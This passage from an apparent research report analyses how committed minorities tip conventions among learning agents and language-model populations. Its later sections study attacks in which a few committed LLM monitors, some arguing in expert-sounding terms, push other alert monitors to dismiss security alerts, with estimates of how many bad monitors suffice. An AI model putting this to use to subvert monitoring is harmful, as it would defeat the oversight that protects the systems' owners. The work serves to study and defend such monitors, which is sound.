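The adversary is effective because it always favours y. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies faults that favour neither convention. In its coordination game, both conventions have the same payoff, and each message about a neighbour's action is reversed with probability p. If agents respond to the average effect of this noise, they behave exactly as if β were multiplied by 1 − 2p. Reversing 10% of messages therefore lowers the effective β by a fifth, so agents play more randomly, but neither convention gains an advantage.

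A fixed adversary is weaker in a dense network. Each agent the adversary reaches adds 1 to the score of "all y", while each link in the network adds *a* to the lead of "all x". If the adversary reaches *k* agents, "all y" scores higher only if *a* is below *k*/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of links. For an adversary that reaches one agent, the limit is 1/10 when ten agents form a ring, which has 10 links, and 1/45 when all ten are linked to one another, which takes 45 links.

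Density also weakens a random adversary, though less than a fixed one. In the fully connected group, five agents must choose y at a loss, one after another, before y becomes the best reply for the rest. A random adversary can be beside the right agent each time and reduce that agent's loss by 1, so the adversary succeeds if a is below 5/45, or 1/9. The fixed adversary can help with only one of the five switches.

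The twelve alert monitors are fully connected, and a = 0 in their game. Suppose they were log-linear learners and each monitor's payoff were the number of partners it matched. With twelve sound monitors, the path from escalating to dismissing has a resistance of 11 + 9 + 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 36, and so does the path back. If one monitor always dismisses, the resistance of the path to dismissing falls to 9 + 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 25, while that of the path back stays at 36. One stubborn monitor is therefore enough to make dismissing the only stochastically stable convention.

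### Whether the long run ever comes

The population may take too long to reach the predicted convention for the prediction to matter. A resistance of 25 is still a large barrier, and stochastic stability describes behaviour only as mistakes become vanishingly rare, which is when waiting times are longest. *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) bounds how long log-linear learning takes to converge, but only for populations in which everyone follows the rule.

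Brown and colleagues tested the objection by simulation. They started with ten agents in a ring, all playing x, set β to 2, and measured the average number of steps until all ten first played y. When it could reach only one agent, the random adversary took nearly a hundred times as long at a = 0.6 as at a = 0.4. The fixed adversary took at least twice as long as the random one when a was 0.4 or more. The mobile adversary was at least ten times as fast as either when it could reach few agents and a was large, and it improved most when its reach rose from two agents to three.

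These times follow the theory only loosely. At a = 0.6, y is not stochastically stable against a random adversary, yet the population still reached it. The simulations also recorded only the first time the population reached y, and a population that makes frequent mistakes may soon leave it. For a ring of three agents, Brown and colleagues calculated how often the population plays y in the long run. At a = 0.375, between the thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2, reducing the noise made the population play y more often with a random adversary and less often with a fixed one, as the theorems predict.

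The prediction is much less useful for a larger ring. Suppose a = 0.3, a random adversary reaches one agent in ten, and β is so high that agents almost never err. An x-player at the edge of a group of y-players switches to y only when the adversary is beside it, in one decision out of ten, while a y-player at the edge switches back to x in nine out of ten. At these odds, a lone y-player converts the whole ring about once in 70 million attempts.

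That handicap is constant, so its effect disappears in the limit, but y overtakes x only when β is close to 50. At that β, an agent surrounded by x-players tries y less than once in 10³⁴ decisions, even with the adversary beside it. If the adversary reaches five agents at a time, the edge moves equally easily in both directions and one attempt in ten succeeds. At β = 10, the population is then more than fifty times as likely to be at "all y" as at "all x". A single moving adversary is enough in the limit, as the theorem states, but on a ring of ten it would need to reach more agents at a time to matter in practice.

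Change can be fast when agents interact only with a few neighbours. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the speed depends heavily on who interacts with whom. If 100 agents play the basic game with a = 0.3 and anyone may meet anyone, 44 must try x at about the same time to move the population from y to x. On a ring of any length, one is enough, because x is then the best reply for its neighbours. Local interaction speeds up the return to x, but it also speeds up the spread of y if an adversary can keep the agents it wins over from switching back.

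Some researchers avoid the limit. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) keeps β finite and uses the network to compensate for the agents' mistakes. In *Truncated Noisy Best-Response Algorithms*, Singh and Brown (2026) forbid mistakes that lose more than a set amount. They point out that log-linear learning finds the best outcome by making every outcome recur, including terrible ones. For a class of two-player games without an adversary, they prove that limiting mistakes this way still leads to some good outcomes and rules out arbitrarily bad ones.

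On the ring of ten, a limit of this kind could protect the good convention, but it could also prevent a return to it. If agents never made a mistake that lost more than 1.5, an adversary that added 1 to the payoff for y could not start a move away from x, because that requires a loss of 1.6. But a population already at "all y" could not start to move back either, because that requires a loss of 2.

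### Adversaries with other information and aims

An adversary may want to do as much damage as possible instead of spreading one convention. *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games* (Paarporn, Canty and colleagues, 2019) studies an adversary whose fake neighbours can play either x or y. If it converts everyone to y, the agents still earn 1/(1 + a) of the best possible total, or 77% at a = 0.3. It does more harm by keeping the population divided, because a link between an x-player and a y-player earns nothing. At a = 0.3, the worst pattern on a large ring repeats two x-players followed by four y-players, and the agents earn only 55% of the best possible total.

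An adversary that cannot move must reach every agent to hold that pattern in place. One that knows the network and can respond to the agents' actions needs to reach only two thirds of them. Paarporn and colleagues also found that when the adversary can reach less than a share *a* of the agents, moving without knowing the network does more damage than knowing the network and staying put. Above that share, knowing the network does more damage.

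Researchers confirmed that rings with few links are the easiest to attack. If each agent is linked to the nearest m agents on either side, an adversary that does not know the network can do no damage when a is at least 1/m, however many agents it influences. At a = 0.3, four neighbours on each side are enough to prevent damage. The adversary's aim also matters in network design, and *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games* (2020) studies the cost of mistaking an "advertiser" for a "malicious" adversary.

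A theorem by Collins, Hines and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments*, can be used to show that x is safe even against an adversary that responds to events. They intended it for payoffs that change with past behaviour, such as the benefit of wearing a mask during an epidemic. Under log-linear learning, x remains stochastically stable if its payoff is never lower, and y's never higher, than in some fixed game where x is stochastically stable.

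The fixed game could give every agent a permanent fake neighbour that plays y. If x wins even then, an adversary with at most one fake neighbour per agent cannot displace x by moving the fake neighbours around. By the scores used above, x wins this game on a ring if a is above 1, and in a fully connected group of ten if a is above 10/45, about 0.22.

### When agents see only their own payoffs

Unlike log-linear learners, which can observe their neighbours' actions, the agents in *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) observe only their own actions and payoffs. An example is turbines in a wind farm, which slow the wind for the turbines behind them. An existing algorithm leads such agents to the outcome with the highest total payoff, provided every group of agents can affect someone outside it. Under this algorithm, an agent usually repeats its current action. When its payoff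 changes, it is likely to start choosing at random, and it is more likely to settle down again when its payoff is high.

A single stubborn agent can keep the others from settling on the best outcome, even by playing its own part in that outcome. In one of their examples, three players each choose A or B. The best outcome has player 1 on A and the other two on B, with payoffs of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. If player 3 always plays B, player 1 gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B whatever player 2 does. Player 1 therefore learns to play B, and player 2's payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.1. When player 3 is also learning, player 2's random choices can disturb player 3, whose own random choices then disturb player 1. This can't happen when player 3 always plays B.

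Shah and Marden proved that no learning rule based only on an agent's own actions and payoffs can avoid this in every game of this kind. They changed player 2's payoff in the best outcome from 0.9 to 0, which makes B the right choice for player 1. Player 1 sees the same payoffs in both versions, so no such rule can lead it to A in one and B in the other. An agent that acts at random also does damage, because under the existing algorithm it keeps all the others choosing at random almost all the time.

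A selfish agent can also steer the result towards its own interest. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5 and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 0.8, the algorithm leads two honest learners to cooperate. But if one learner feeds the algorithm false payoffs, entering 0.9 when it really receives 0.8 and 0.02 when it really receives 0.5, the pair settles on the outcome in which the dishonest learner defects and the honest one cooperates. Shah and Marden concluded that no algorithm that maximises the total payoff from such limited information can remove every agent's incentive to deviate, because the same trick works against all of them.

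## How large a committed minority must be

To measure a critical mass, researchers let a population settle on a convention, plant agents that always use an alternative, and raise their number until everyone else follows. Most use the naming game, in which both words earn the same reward, so an agent that knew the whole population's behaviour would switch only when half of its possible partners had. Most measured critical masses are smaller than half, but in populations of language models they range from zero to two thirds of the agents.

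### Why less than half is enough

In the simplest version, the minimal naming game, each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker picks a word from its list at random and says it to a listener. If the listener already has the word, both delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. A committed agent always says the new word and never changes its list.

Jierui Xie and colleagues showed in 2011 that about 10% of the population is enough in this game. Let p be the committed share. Among the learners, let u be the share of the population that knows only the new word, v the share that knows only the old one, and w the share that knows both. If anyone may meet anyone, these shares change at the rates

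du/dt = −uv + w² + uw + 1.5pw

dv/dt = −uv + w² + vw − pv.

The last term, −pv, counts the agents that knew only the old word until a committed agent spoke to them. Up to p ≈ 9.8%, the shares settle at values where most agents still use the old word. At that threshold, about 65% of the population still knows only the old word, but a slightly larger committed minority converts everyone. The critical mass is so low because an agent that knows both words says the new one half the time, so it spreads the new word before abandoning the old one.

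Xie and colleagues also found that the time to full conversion grows only logarithmically with population size when the minority is above the critical mass, but exponentially when it is below. A minority below the critical mass may therefore still convert a group of a dozen, but it has practically no chance in a group of thousands.

Language models in the naming game keep a record of recent interactions instead of a word list. A simple model shows what this does to the critical mass. Suppose a learner uses the new word whenever at least k of its last five partners did. If s is the share of all agents using the new word, a large population can stay at s only when

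s = p + (1 − p)F(s),

where F(s) is the probability that at least k of five random partners used the new word. For small p, the equation has a solution at which the new word stops spreading. That solution disappears at a certain p, and then the new word spreads to everyone.

| Uses of the new word, out of five, that make an agent switch | Game in which a best-replier would follow this rule | Critical mass |
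|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any game with a threshold below one fifth | A single agent |
| 2 | Stag hunt with a threshold of one quarter | 3% |
| 3 | Two words that pay the same (one half) | 17% |
| 4 | Basic game with a = 1 (two thirds) | 40% |

In the third row, agents follow the majority of what they remember. A committed minority of one sixth of the population can still tip the rest, because small samples mislead some agents into switching early. A memory of three interactions lowers the critical mass to one ninth, and a very long memory raises it towards one half.

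The stag hunt is more fragile when agents have limited memory. If agents know everyone's behaviour, it takes six committed hare hunters in a group of 24 to make hare the better choice. When they remember only five partners, one committed hare hunter, or 4% of the group, already exceeds the critical mass.

Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, note that researchers generally estimate the minimum committed share by simulation. As their title indicates, they emphasize curves like F, which link what an agent sees to what it does. Theoretical estimates run from 10% to 40%, depending on the assumptions.

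Some models have no fixed threshold. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) describes a model in which ordinary agents adopt whichever convention has been more common around them, and committed agents can move by swapping places with a neighbour. In many set-ups the committed agents always won eventually, so the researchers measured how long it took instead. Movement shortened that time more than anything else. A measured critical mass therefore depends partly on how long the experiment runs.

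### The experiment with people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested the idea on people. Partners drawn from a larger group each chose a name at the same time, earned a reward if the names matched, and then saw each other's choice. Once a group had settled on a name as its convention, a committed minority kept choosing a different one.

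Minorities consistently overturned the convention once they reached a critical mass, which lay between 21% and 25% of the group. Later work usually gives the figure as 25%, which is two and a half times the threshold in the minimal naming game and a little above the 17% threshold for agents that follow the majority of their last five partners.

Estimates of the committed minority needed to change a human convention vary too widely to give a single figure. Ashery and colleagues cite 30% to 40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership, and as little as 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes. These estimates may not measure the same thing, because outside the laboratory nobody controls who is committed or how much people gain by matching each other.

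### Critical masses in language models

Ashery and colleagues ran the same kind of test on four language models, using the letters Q and M as the two words. Every agent started with a memory full of successful interactions using one letter, and the researchers then added agents that always produced the other. For three of the models, they counted a convention as overturned if the group was coordinating on the new letter within 30 rounds. A round has as many interactions as there are agents, so each agent had about 60 chances to change.

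The critical mass depended on the model and on which letter the group started with. In the table, the "strong" letter is the one that groups of that model's agents settle on more often when they start with empty memories, and the "weak" letter is the other.

| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn the weak letter | Committed agents needed to overturn the strong letter |
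|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The often-quoted range of 2% to 67% comes from this table. At 67%, the committed agents are a majority. The 2% is a single agent among 48, and it comes from the least demanding test. Ashery and colleagues gave the Llama 3 agents a memory of only three interactions and ran the test three times, compared with ten for the other models. Under the majority rule above, a memory of three would lower the critical mass from 17% to 11%. That partly explains Llama 3's low figures, but not the sixfold gap between the figures for its two letters.

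### Where strong and weak conventions come from

Individual preferences don't seem to explain why groups favored one letter, because agents with no memory showed no clear preference. Llama 3.1 agents chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first moves, which is within the range of chance, but all 40 groups settled on M. Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less than half the time, and all 40 of their groups also settled on it. The imbalance was milder with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups split 26 to 14.

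The bias appears only once agents have past interactions to remember. A Llama 3.1 agent that has failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, plays M 85% of the time in its third interaction. An agent with the opposite history, Q against M and then M against Q, plays Q only 45% of the time. The two histories differ only in that the letters are swapped, but the agents favor M, so each round of failures leaves slightly more of them playing it. Other agents then meet M more often and succeed with it more often, which increases the imbalance.

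The same asymmetry explains why fewer committed agents can overturn a weak convention. If an agent leans towards the new letter, a couple of mismatches with committed agents may be enough to make it switch, and it then passes the letter on. If it leans towards the old letter, it needs more evidence and soon returns to the old one. A small leaning in each agent therefore makes a very large difference to how many committed agents are needed. In the simple model above, the critical mass rises from 3% to 40% when agents need four uses of the new letter out of five, rather than two, to switch.

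Observing an undisturbed group may not reveal that its convention is weak. Without committed agents, the Llama 3 groups stayed on the weak letter as steadily as on the strong one, yet one committed agent was enough to overturn the weak letter. The Llama 3.1 groups left the weak letter at once on their own. They also strayed slightly from the strong letter when undisturbed, but their leaning toward it kept bringing them back, and overturning it took ten committed agents. A convention with occasional lapses can therefore be much harder to overturn than one with none.

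### How group size changes the picture

All these groups had 24 or 48 agents, while real systems may have thousands. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how the preferred convention depends on the number of agents. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five interactions can have only 1,365 different memories, so the researchers could replace the models with probability tables and simulate large groups. They used four models and eleven pairs of words with social connotations, such as "old" and "young".

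Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

- It amplified them. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o groups settled on "Mexican" over "American" more often than the individual agents' leaning towards it would suggest.
- It created preferences where individual agents had none, as with "White" and "African", where groups of both models favoured "African".
- It reversed them. A single Llama 3.1 agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favour "gay".

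The minimal naming game can produce only the first of these effects. The direction also depends on the model. For "her" and "his", groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 favoured "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 favoured "his", even though individual agents started from almost the same point.

Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the chance of settling on the strong word was 60% among 3 agents, 72% among 10, 98% among 100 and 100% among 1,000. Either word can take over a small group within a few rounds if it gets a lucky start, but luck averages out in a large group, so the agents' small leanings decide the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

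Flint and colleagues then asked what happens when a tiny share of agents deviates in a very large group that already agrees on a word. In most cases, either the weak convention was unstable and any deviation from it grew, or both conventions were stable and small deviations died out. The main experiments did not include committed agents, but this result matters for critical masses. If a convention is unstable, adding more sound agents doesn't protect it, because one deviation can start the change in a population of any size. If it is stable, the number of committed agents needed to overturn it should grow roughly in proportion to the population, so a single agent matters less as the population grows.

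Passaro and colleagues measured this directly, using the same probability tables in populations of 10,000 where anyone could meet anyone. They defined the critical mass as the smallest committed share that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. The medians over the word pairs were as follows:

| Model | Critical mass against the weak word | Critical mass against the strong word |
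|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 16.6% |
| Phi-4 | 26.2% | 28.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 23.0% | 43.5% |

Overturning the strong word took a larger minority than overturning the weak word in 34 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, with four ties. Llama 3.1's weak words were as easy to overturn among 10,000 agents as among 24. The search was accurate only to about one percentage point, so Llama 3.1's critical mass of 0.2% is best read as "under 1%". For the other three models, overturning even the weak word took at least a tenth of the 10,000 agents, or about a thousand. Connecting the agents in a network usually lowered the critical mass, especially when the committed agents held the best-connected positions.

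The danger for a designer is a good convention that runs against the model's leaning. Instructions or a favourable start may establish it, and it may last a long time, but it would be the weak convention, and very few agents could overturn it. Testing a pair of agents would not reliably reveal the problem. For Llama 3.1 with "straight" and "gay", such a test would even have pointed to the wrong word.

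### The benchmark of twelve models

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve open-weight models with the results of well-known experiments on people. In the naming game, 24 agents with a memory of five interactions chose from ten names, and the committed minority ranged from 10% to 40%. Bin Tareaf defined the critical mass as the smallest tested share that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs.

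| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Overturned at 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| Overturned at 30% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
| Overturned at 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3-mini |
| Not overturned at any tested share | Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B |
| No convention formed | Qwen1.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Not tested | R1-Distill-7B |

None of the seven estimates falls within the human range of 21% to 25%. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since Qwen3 14B had a higher critical mass than both the smaller Qwen3 models and the larger one.

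The difference between the models and people is less clear than it sounds. In a group of 24, the human range corresponds to five or six agents. Two of the models miss that range by about one agent at most, since 20% of 24 is nearly five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five agents out of 24 also come to 20.8%, just below the range. The models that needed 40% or more are better evidence of a real difference. The safer conclusion is that the human figure of 25% is a poor guide to any particular model, and that as a safety margin it would be too high for some models and too low for others.

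The benchmark also raises doubts about what a convention among language models is. Six models formed one by the fiftieth interaction, the earliest point at which the test could detect it. Transcripts remained for five of these, and in all five the first twenty interactions were all matches on the first name in the list. The agents didn't need to learn from each other because they all made the same first choice. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the names in a different order, the same five models needed 75 to 129 interactions, but each group still agreed on one name. So most of these conventions rest partly on a shared preference for a name and partly on experience, and a committed minority that pushes another name has to overcome both.

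Another objection is that the models are repeating published results of these experiments from their training data. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued in 2025 that the existing evidence could not rule this out. The critical masses vary widely, which counts against a simple version of the objection, because a group of models repeating the literature should tip at about 25%. Ashery and colleagues also replaced the letters with random six-character strings, which could not have appeared in earlier naming games, and the groups still developed strong preferences. The models could still have recognised the general form of the game and learned from their training data that players are supposed to converge.

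### More than two conventions

A critical mass measured with two words reflects how hard it is to move a population directly from one to the other. When more conventions are available, a population may also reach the target convention by way of a third one, which Ariel Flint and colleagues called "indirect tipping" in September 2026. Passaro and colleagues, who tested only two words at a time, note that such routes change how difficult an attack is.

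This is possible because a convention may be strong against one rival and weak against another, just as Llama 3's M took six committed agents to overturn and its Q took only one. A high critical mass against the harmful alternative therefore doesn't show that a population is safe from it. The rival that can most easily overturn the current convention also matters, even if that rival is harmless in itself.

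### How often one agent was enough

A single committed agent was rarely enough to overturn a convention. It did so in one of the eight tests by Ashery and colleagues, and in another the convention collapsed without any committed agents. In the twelve-model benchmark, no convention fell when 10% of the agents were committed, which is two or three out of 24.

Passaro and colleagues found the most extreme cases, all with Llama 3.1. In networks of 10,000 agents, the weak convention survived without an adversary in nine word pairs, and between 1 and 32 committed agents overturned it in six of them. In two other pairs, it did not survive even without an adversary. In all six overturned pairs, the agents already leaned towards the word that the committed agents were pushing. The committed agents caused the first few mismatches, and this existing leaning then led the rest of the population to switch.

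One bad monitor among twelve is 8% of the group. Only one of the median critical masses for 10,000 agents is lower, the one for Llama 3.1's weak words. If the monitors had no leaning and followed the majority of their last five partners, the critical mass would be about 17%, so one dismisser would fall short and two would be at the threshold. Chance matters more in so small a group, so two dismissers could fail or one could succeed. If the model leans towards dismissing doubtful alerts, one could be enough.

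### What arbitrary words can and cannot show

The experiments are easy to interpret because they use arbitrary words. The payoffs are equal and the committed agents offer no arguments, so if the population switches, repeated mismatches alone must be able to change a convention. At least that result should carry over to conventions that matter.

There is little reason to expect the percentages measured for letters to hold for security alerts, since the critical mass for Llama 3 changed sixfold when the two letters swapped places. A model trained to avoid harm may resist a harmful convention more firmly than an arbitrary one, which would raise the critical mass. But dismissing an alert can also be easier or seem more reasonable, which would help the attacker. Flint and colleagues caution that the biases they measured arise within the coordination game and do not directly correspond to misalignment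 with human values.

Agents that respond to payoffs need more evidence before they switch to a convention that gives them a lower payoff, so the critical mass is larger. In the simple model, it rises from 17% to 40% with a = 1. If the new convention harms only outsiders, as with the monitors, the equal-payoff experiments are the closer comparison.

Even within the naming game, small changes to the prompt can alter the result. Bin Tareaf found that Phi-3 groups formed conventions in 90% of runs when each agent's persona was written as a sentence, but stopped forming them when it was laid out as a table. Giving Llama-3.1-8B agents a self-interested persona took their groups from never forming a convention to always forming one. The models in these experiments were also either small or released in 2025 or earlier, and this report has no comparable measurements for the leading models of late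 2026. The critical mass of a deployed system would have to be measured with that system's own model, prompt and decision, starting from the convention it is supposed to keep.

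## Whether the population returns when the bad agents leave

Based on payoffs alone, a bad convention should outlast the agents that brought it about. Two experiments from 2026 tested this on language models and got different results. De Marzo and colleagues found that populations stayed in the new state after the committed agents left. Magistrali and Shani found that their alert monitors returned, on average, to about their original level of dismissal. A single equation accounts for both results, and which one it predicts depends on how steeply each agent responds to what the others do.

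### When a second stable state can exist

Let x be the share of agents that dismiss an alert, and let F(x) be the probability that an agent dismisses it when a share x of the population does. If F(x) is larger than x, dismissal spreads, and if F(x) is smaller, dismissal declines. The population can therefore stay at a level only where

F(x) = x.

Suppose F(x) = x at both 10% and 90%. Then F(x) rises by as much as x does between those levels, so its average slope there is exactly one. If the slope is below one everywhere, there can be only one steady level, and the population drifts back to it from wherever an attack has pushed it. Two stable levels require a slope above one somewhere between them, where one more dismisser in a hundred makes each agent more than one percentage point more likely to dismiss.

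F(x) can cross x more than once only if the response is steep, but a steep response does not guarantee this. Agents may lean so strongly towards one action that F(x) crosses x only once, however steep the curve is in the middle.

### Populations that stayed in the new state

In the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, agents without any memory saw all the others' current opinions and chose which of two to support, with no reward for agreeing. Let m be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B, so that m is 1 when everyone supports A, 0 when the population is evenly split and −1 when everyone supports B. The S-shaped curve that fits an agent's probability of choosing A is

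P(m) = ½(tanh[b(m + h)] + 1),

where the function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number b measures conformity, and at b = 0 agents choose at random. The number h measures the model's own bias. A positive h favours A and has the same effect as adding h to the majority that the agent sees.

The condition for a steady level becomes m = tanh[b(m + h)]. The steepest slope of the right-hand side is b, so a second stable state requires b to be above one. The bias must also be weak enough:

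|h| < √(1 − 1/b) − (1/b) artanh √(1 − 1/b).

When both conditions hold, the population can stay in a metastable state, one that lasts very long although the agents' own leanings favour another.

With b = 2, the limit on |h| is about 0.27. A bias of 0.1 is well inside it, and the equation then has three solutions:

| Share supporting the favoured opinion | What the population does there |
|---|---|
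| 99% | Stays |
| 40% | Moves away, up or down, after the slightest disturbance |
| 3.5% | Stays, although every agent leans the other way |

A large population that starts with more than 60% on the disfavoured opinion therefore ends up with nearly everyone on it.

If there are z committed agents for every ordinary one, all supporting B, an ordinary agent sees a mix of (m − z)/(1 + z) instead of m. As z grows, the high solution falls slowly and then disappears at z ≈ 0.28, or about 28 committed agents per 100 ordinary ones. Just before that point, 80% of the ordinary agents still support A, so the level of support is a poor guide to how close the population is to switching.

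If the committed agents then leave, the population stays on B. Returning it to A takes committed agents for A, but only about 11 per 100, because the bias also favors A. Anywhere between 28 per 100 for B and 11 per 100 for A, the population can be in either state depending on its history, which physicists call hysteresis. De Marzo and colleagues observed this by raising and lowering the number of committed agents step by step in a population with 50 ordinary agents. At the same number of committed agents, opinions differed depending on whether that number was rising or falling.

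### How many pairs of opinions were at risk

De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of their opinion pairs fell inside the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The two commercial models were small, fast versions that ran with little or no reasoning. To check the boundary, the researchers started populations with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured opinion, using 20 random pairs for each model. Populations whose pair was inside the predicted region tended to stay on the disfavoured opinion, and those whose pair was outside it returned to the favoured one.

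These shares depend on the prompt and the group size as well as the model. Rewording the introduction to the prompt changed b and h enough to move some pairs across the boundary. In larger groups of up to 500 agents, conformity held steady or rose while bias tended to fall, which puts more pairs at risk. Within each of three model families, the larger model usually conformed more.

The experiment that showed lasting damage used a large attack. The researchers added 35 committed agents, 41% of all agents present, to 50 ordinary copies of Gemma 3 27B that had settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". The ordinary agents switched to "biological sex classification" and did not switch back when the committed agents left. Fewer than 35 might have been enough, since that number was not a measured threshold. When the terms were "renewable energy" and "non-renewable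 energy", even 225 committed agents, 82% of all agents present, caused only a temporary change.

Elsewhere the same paper reports that fewer than 10% can sometimes tip a population of 50 or more, and describes such pairs as deep in the metastable region. Its own formula suggests otherwise. For a model with no bias, the number of committed agents needed grows with conformity:

| Conformity b | Committed agents needed per 100 ordinary ones, with h = 0 |
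|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 32 |

Strongly conforming agents support one another against the attackers, but once they switch, they support the new state just as firmly. The tipping threshold should be below 10% where conformity is only slightly above one, or where the attack pushes the population towards the opinion it already leans to. These populations are also easier to bring back, unless their bias favours the new state.

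### Forecasting an attack from ordinary behaviour

Magistrali and Shani gave their monitors, twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B, much less information. Each monitor met one partner at a time and remembered only its last five interactions. Most of the tests used two alerts about a data transfer to an approved backup vendor. In one, a non-critical log line is missing. In the other, the line arrived late and everything matches, which is slightly better evidence that the transfer is harmless.

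Testing the model alone would have given a poor idea of how the group behaves. A single copy dismissed the alert with the missing line 39% of the time and the alert with complete logs 34%. In groups without any attacker, the rates were about 26% and 54%, so interaction reversed the order and widened the gap.

The researchers therefore measured the response to peers within the group. They let twelve populations of honest agents interact for 15 rounds, sorted the logged decisions by how many of the agent's last five partners had dismissed, and averaged the probability of dismissal for each count. For the alert with the missing line, the averages were:

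| Dismissals among the last five partners | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of dismissing | 21% | 22% | 27% | 35% | 49% | 66% |

To forecast an attack, they assumed that committed agents change how often each count occurs but not how agents respond to it. If k of a monitor's eleven partners always dismiss and the others dismiss at rate m, a random partner dismisses with probability

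φ = (k + (11 − k)m)/11.

Treating the five remembered decisions as independent draws gives the chance of each count. F(m) is the average of the probabilities in the table, weighted by those chances, and the forecast is the level m where F(m) = m. For this alert, the forecast is about 24% without attackers and 48% with six.

The equation is the same as before, but with a measured table in place of the tanh curve. The steepest step in the table, from four dismissals to five, raises the probability by 17 points while the remembered share rises by 20. The slope is at most about 0.86, which is below 1, so the fitted model has only one steady level. For the alert with complete logs, the corresponding limit is 0.90. Committed dismissers raise the steady level, and it should fall back when they leave.

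For the alert with complete logs, the researchers set their forecasts for three sizes of attack before running the attacks. The committed agents backed each dismissal with an expert-sounding argument.

| Committed dismissers among the twelve | Forecast rate among the others | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The three forecasts were off by an average of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for a constant guess of 65% and 11 for assuming the attack would change nothing. With logs from three populations instead of twelve, the typical error was 1.3 points. The official test was lenient, since it required only two of the three forecasts to be within five points, and the constant guess would also have passed.

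The forecasts were less exact elsewhere. Across ten conditions with up to 48 agents, all were within five points, but the average error was 2.3 points, and a straight line fitted to the same logs did better. For the alert with the missing line, six attackers raised dismissal to nearly 60% by the end of the attack, more than ten points above the level predicted from the table. Most of that error arose because agents dismissed the alert more often than agents who remembered the same number of dismissals had before the attack. The errors in the table of three forecasts were small partly because two larger errors cancelled.

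The dismissal rate changed little when a written rule forbade dismissal. The researchers tested an alert that lacked a required record, so policy forbade the monitors to dismiss it. The honest monitors dismissed it 1.1% of the time both without attackers and with six silent attackers, and 4.9% of the time when the six also argued for dismissal.

The predicted rate for complete logs is 54% with no attackers and 60% with two, so a single bad monitor would add only roughly three points.

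### Recovery on average and in individual runs

Magistrali and Shani counted a population as captured when at least three quarters of the honest agents ended each of three consecutive rounds with "dismiss" as their latest decision. After six attackers had captured each population, they tried three remedies, with four runs of each.

| What happened to the six attackers | Runs that ended within five points of their own starting level | Runs captured again later | Rounds of follow-up |
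|---|---|---|---|
| New honest agents with empty memories replaced them | 4 of 4 | 0 | 55 |
| They became honest but had memories from the captured state | 3 of 4 | 0 | 60 |
| They left, and six agents remained | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 90 |

In all three cases, every run left the captured state within nine rounds, and the average dismissal rate ended between 52% and 55%, close to its level before the attack. However, all four populations that lost their attackers without replacement were captured again between rounds 48 and 56. The other groups might also have relapsed with a longer follow-up, so the table does not show which remedy works best.

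An eight-run repeat of the replacement test was inconclusive. The final average was in the predicted range, but the average had not settled near its starting level by round 55, and only four of the eight runs ended close to their own starting levels.

Another experiment compared attacks of different lengths, since a longer attack should be harder to undo if attacks gradually entrench a second state. Six attackers applied pressure for either five or thirty rounds and were then replaced. Dismissal returned to 52.9% after the shorter attack and 53.1% after the longer one. In each group, five of the eight populations ended within five points of their own starting level. The researchers' simulation, which has a single steady level, had predicted that three to seven would, so ordinary fluctuation could explain why some populations did not fully recover. For the alert with the missing line, the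 two final levels differed slightly more than the researchers had allowed for, but dismissal was lower after the longer attack, the opposite of what entrenchment would produce.

Chance also explains how a population with a single steady level can be captured. When members dismiss 54% of the time on average, three quarters of a small group will sometimes be dismissing. In one set of eight populations without attackers, one met the definition of capture, and in another set three did. These monitors also had no firm convention of escalating before the attack, because they already dismissed more than half the time. Their recovery was a return to disagreement, so it doesn't show whether a population that had reliably escalated would do so again.

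### When agents read each other's reasons

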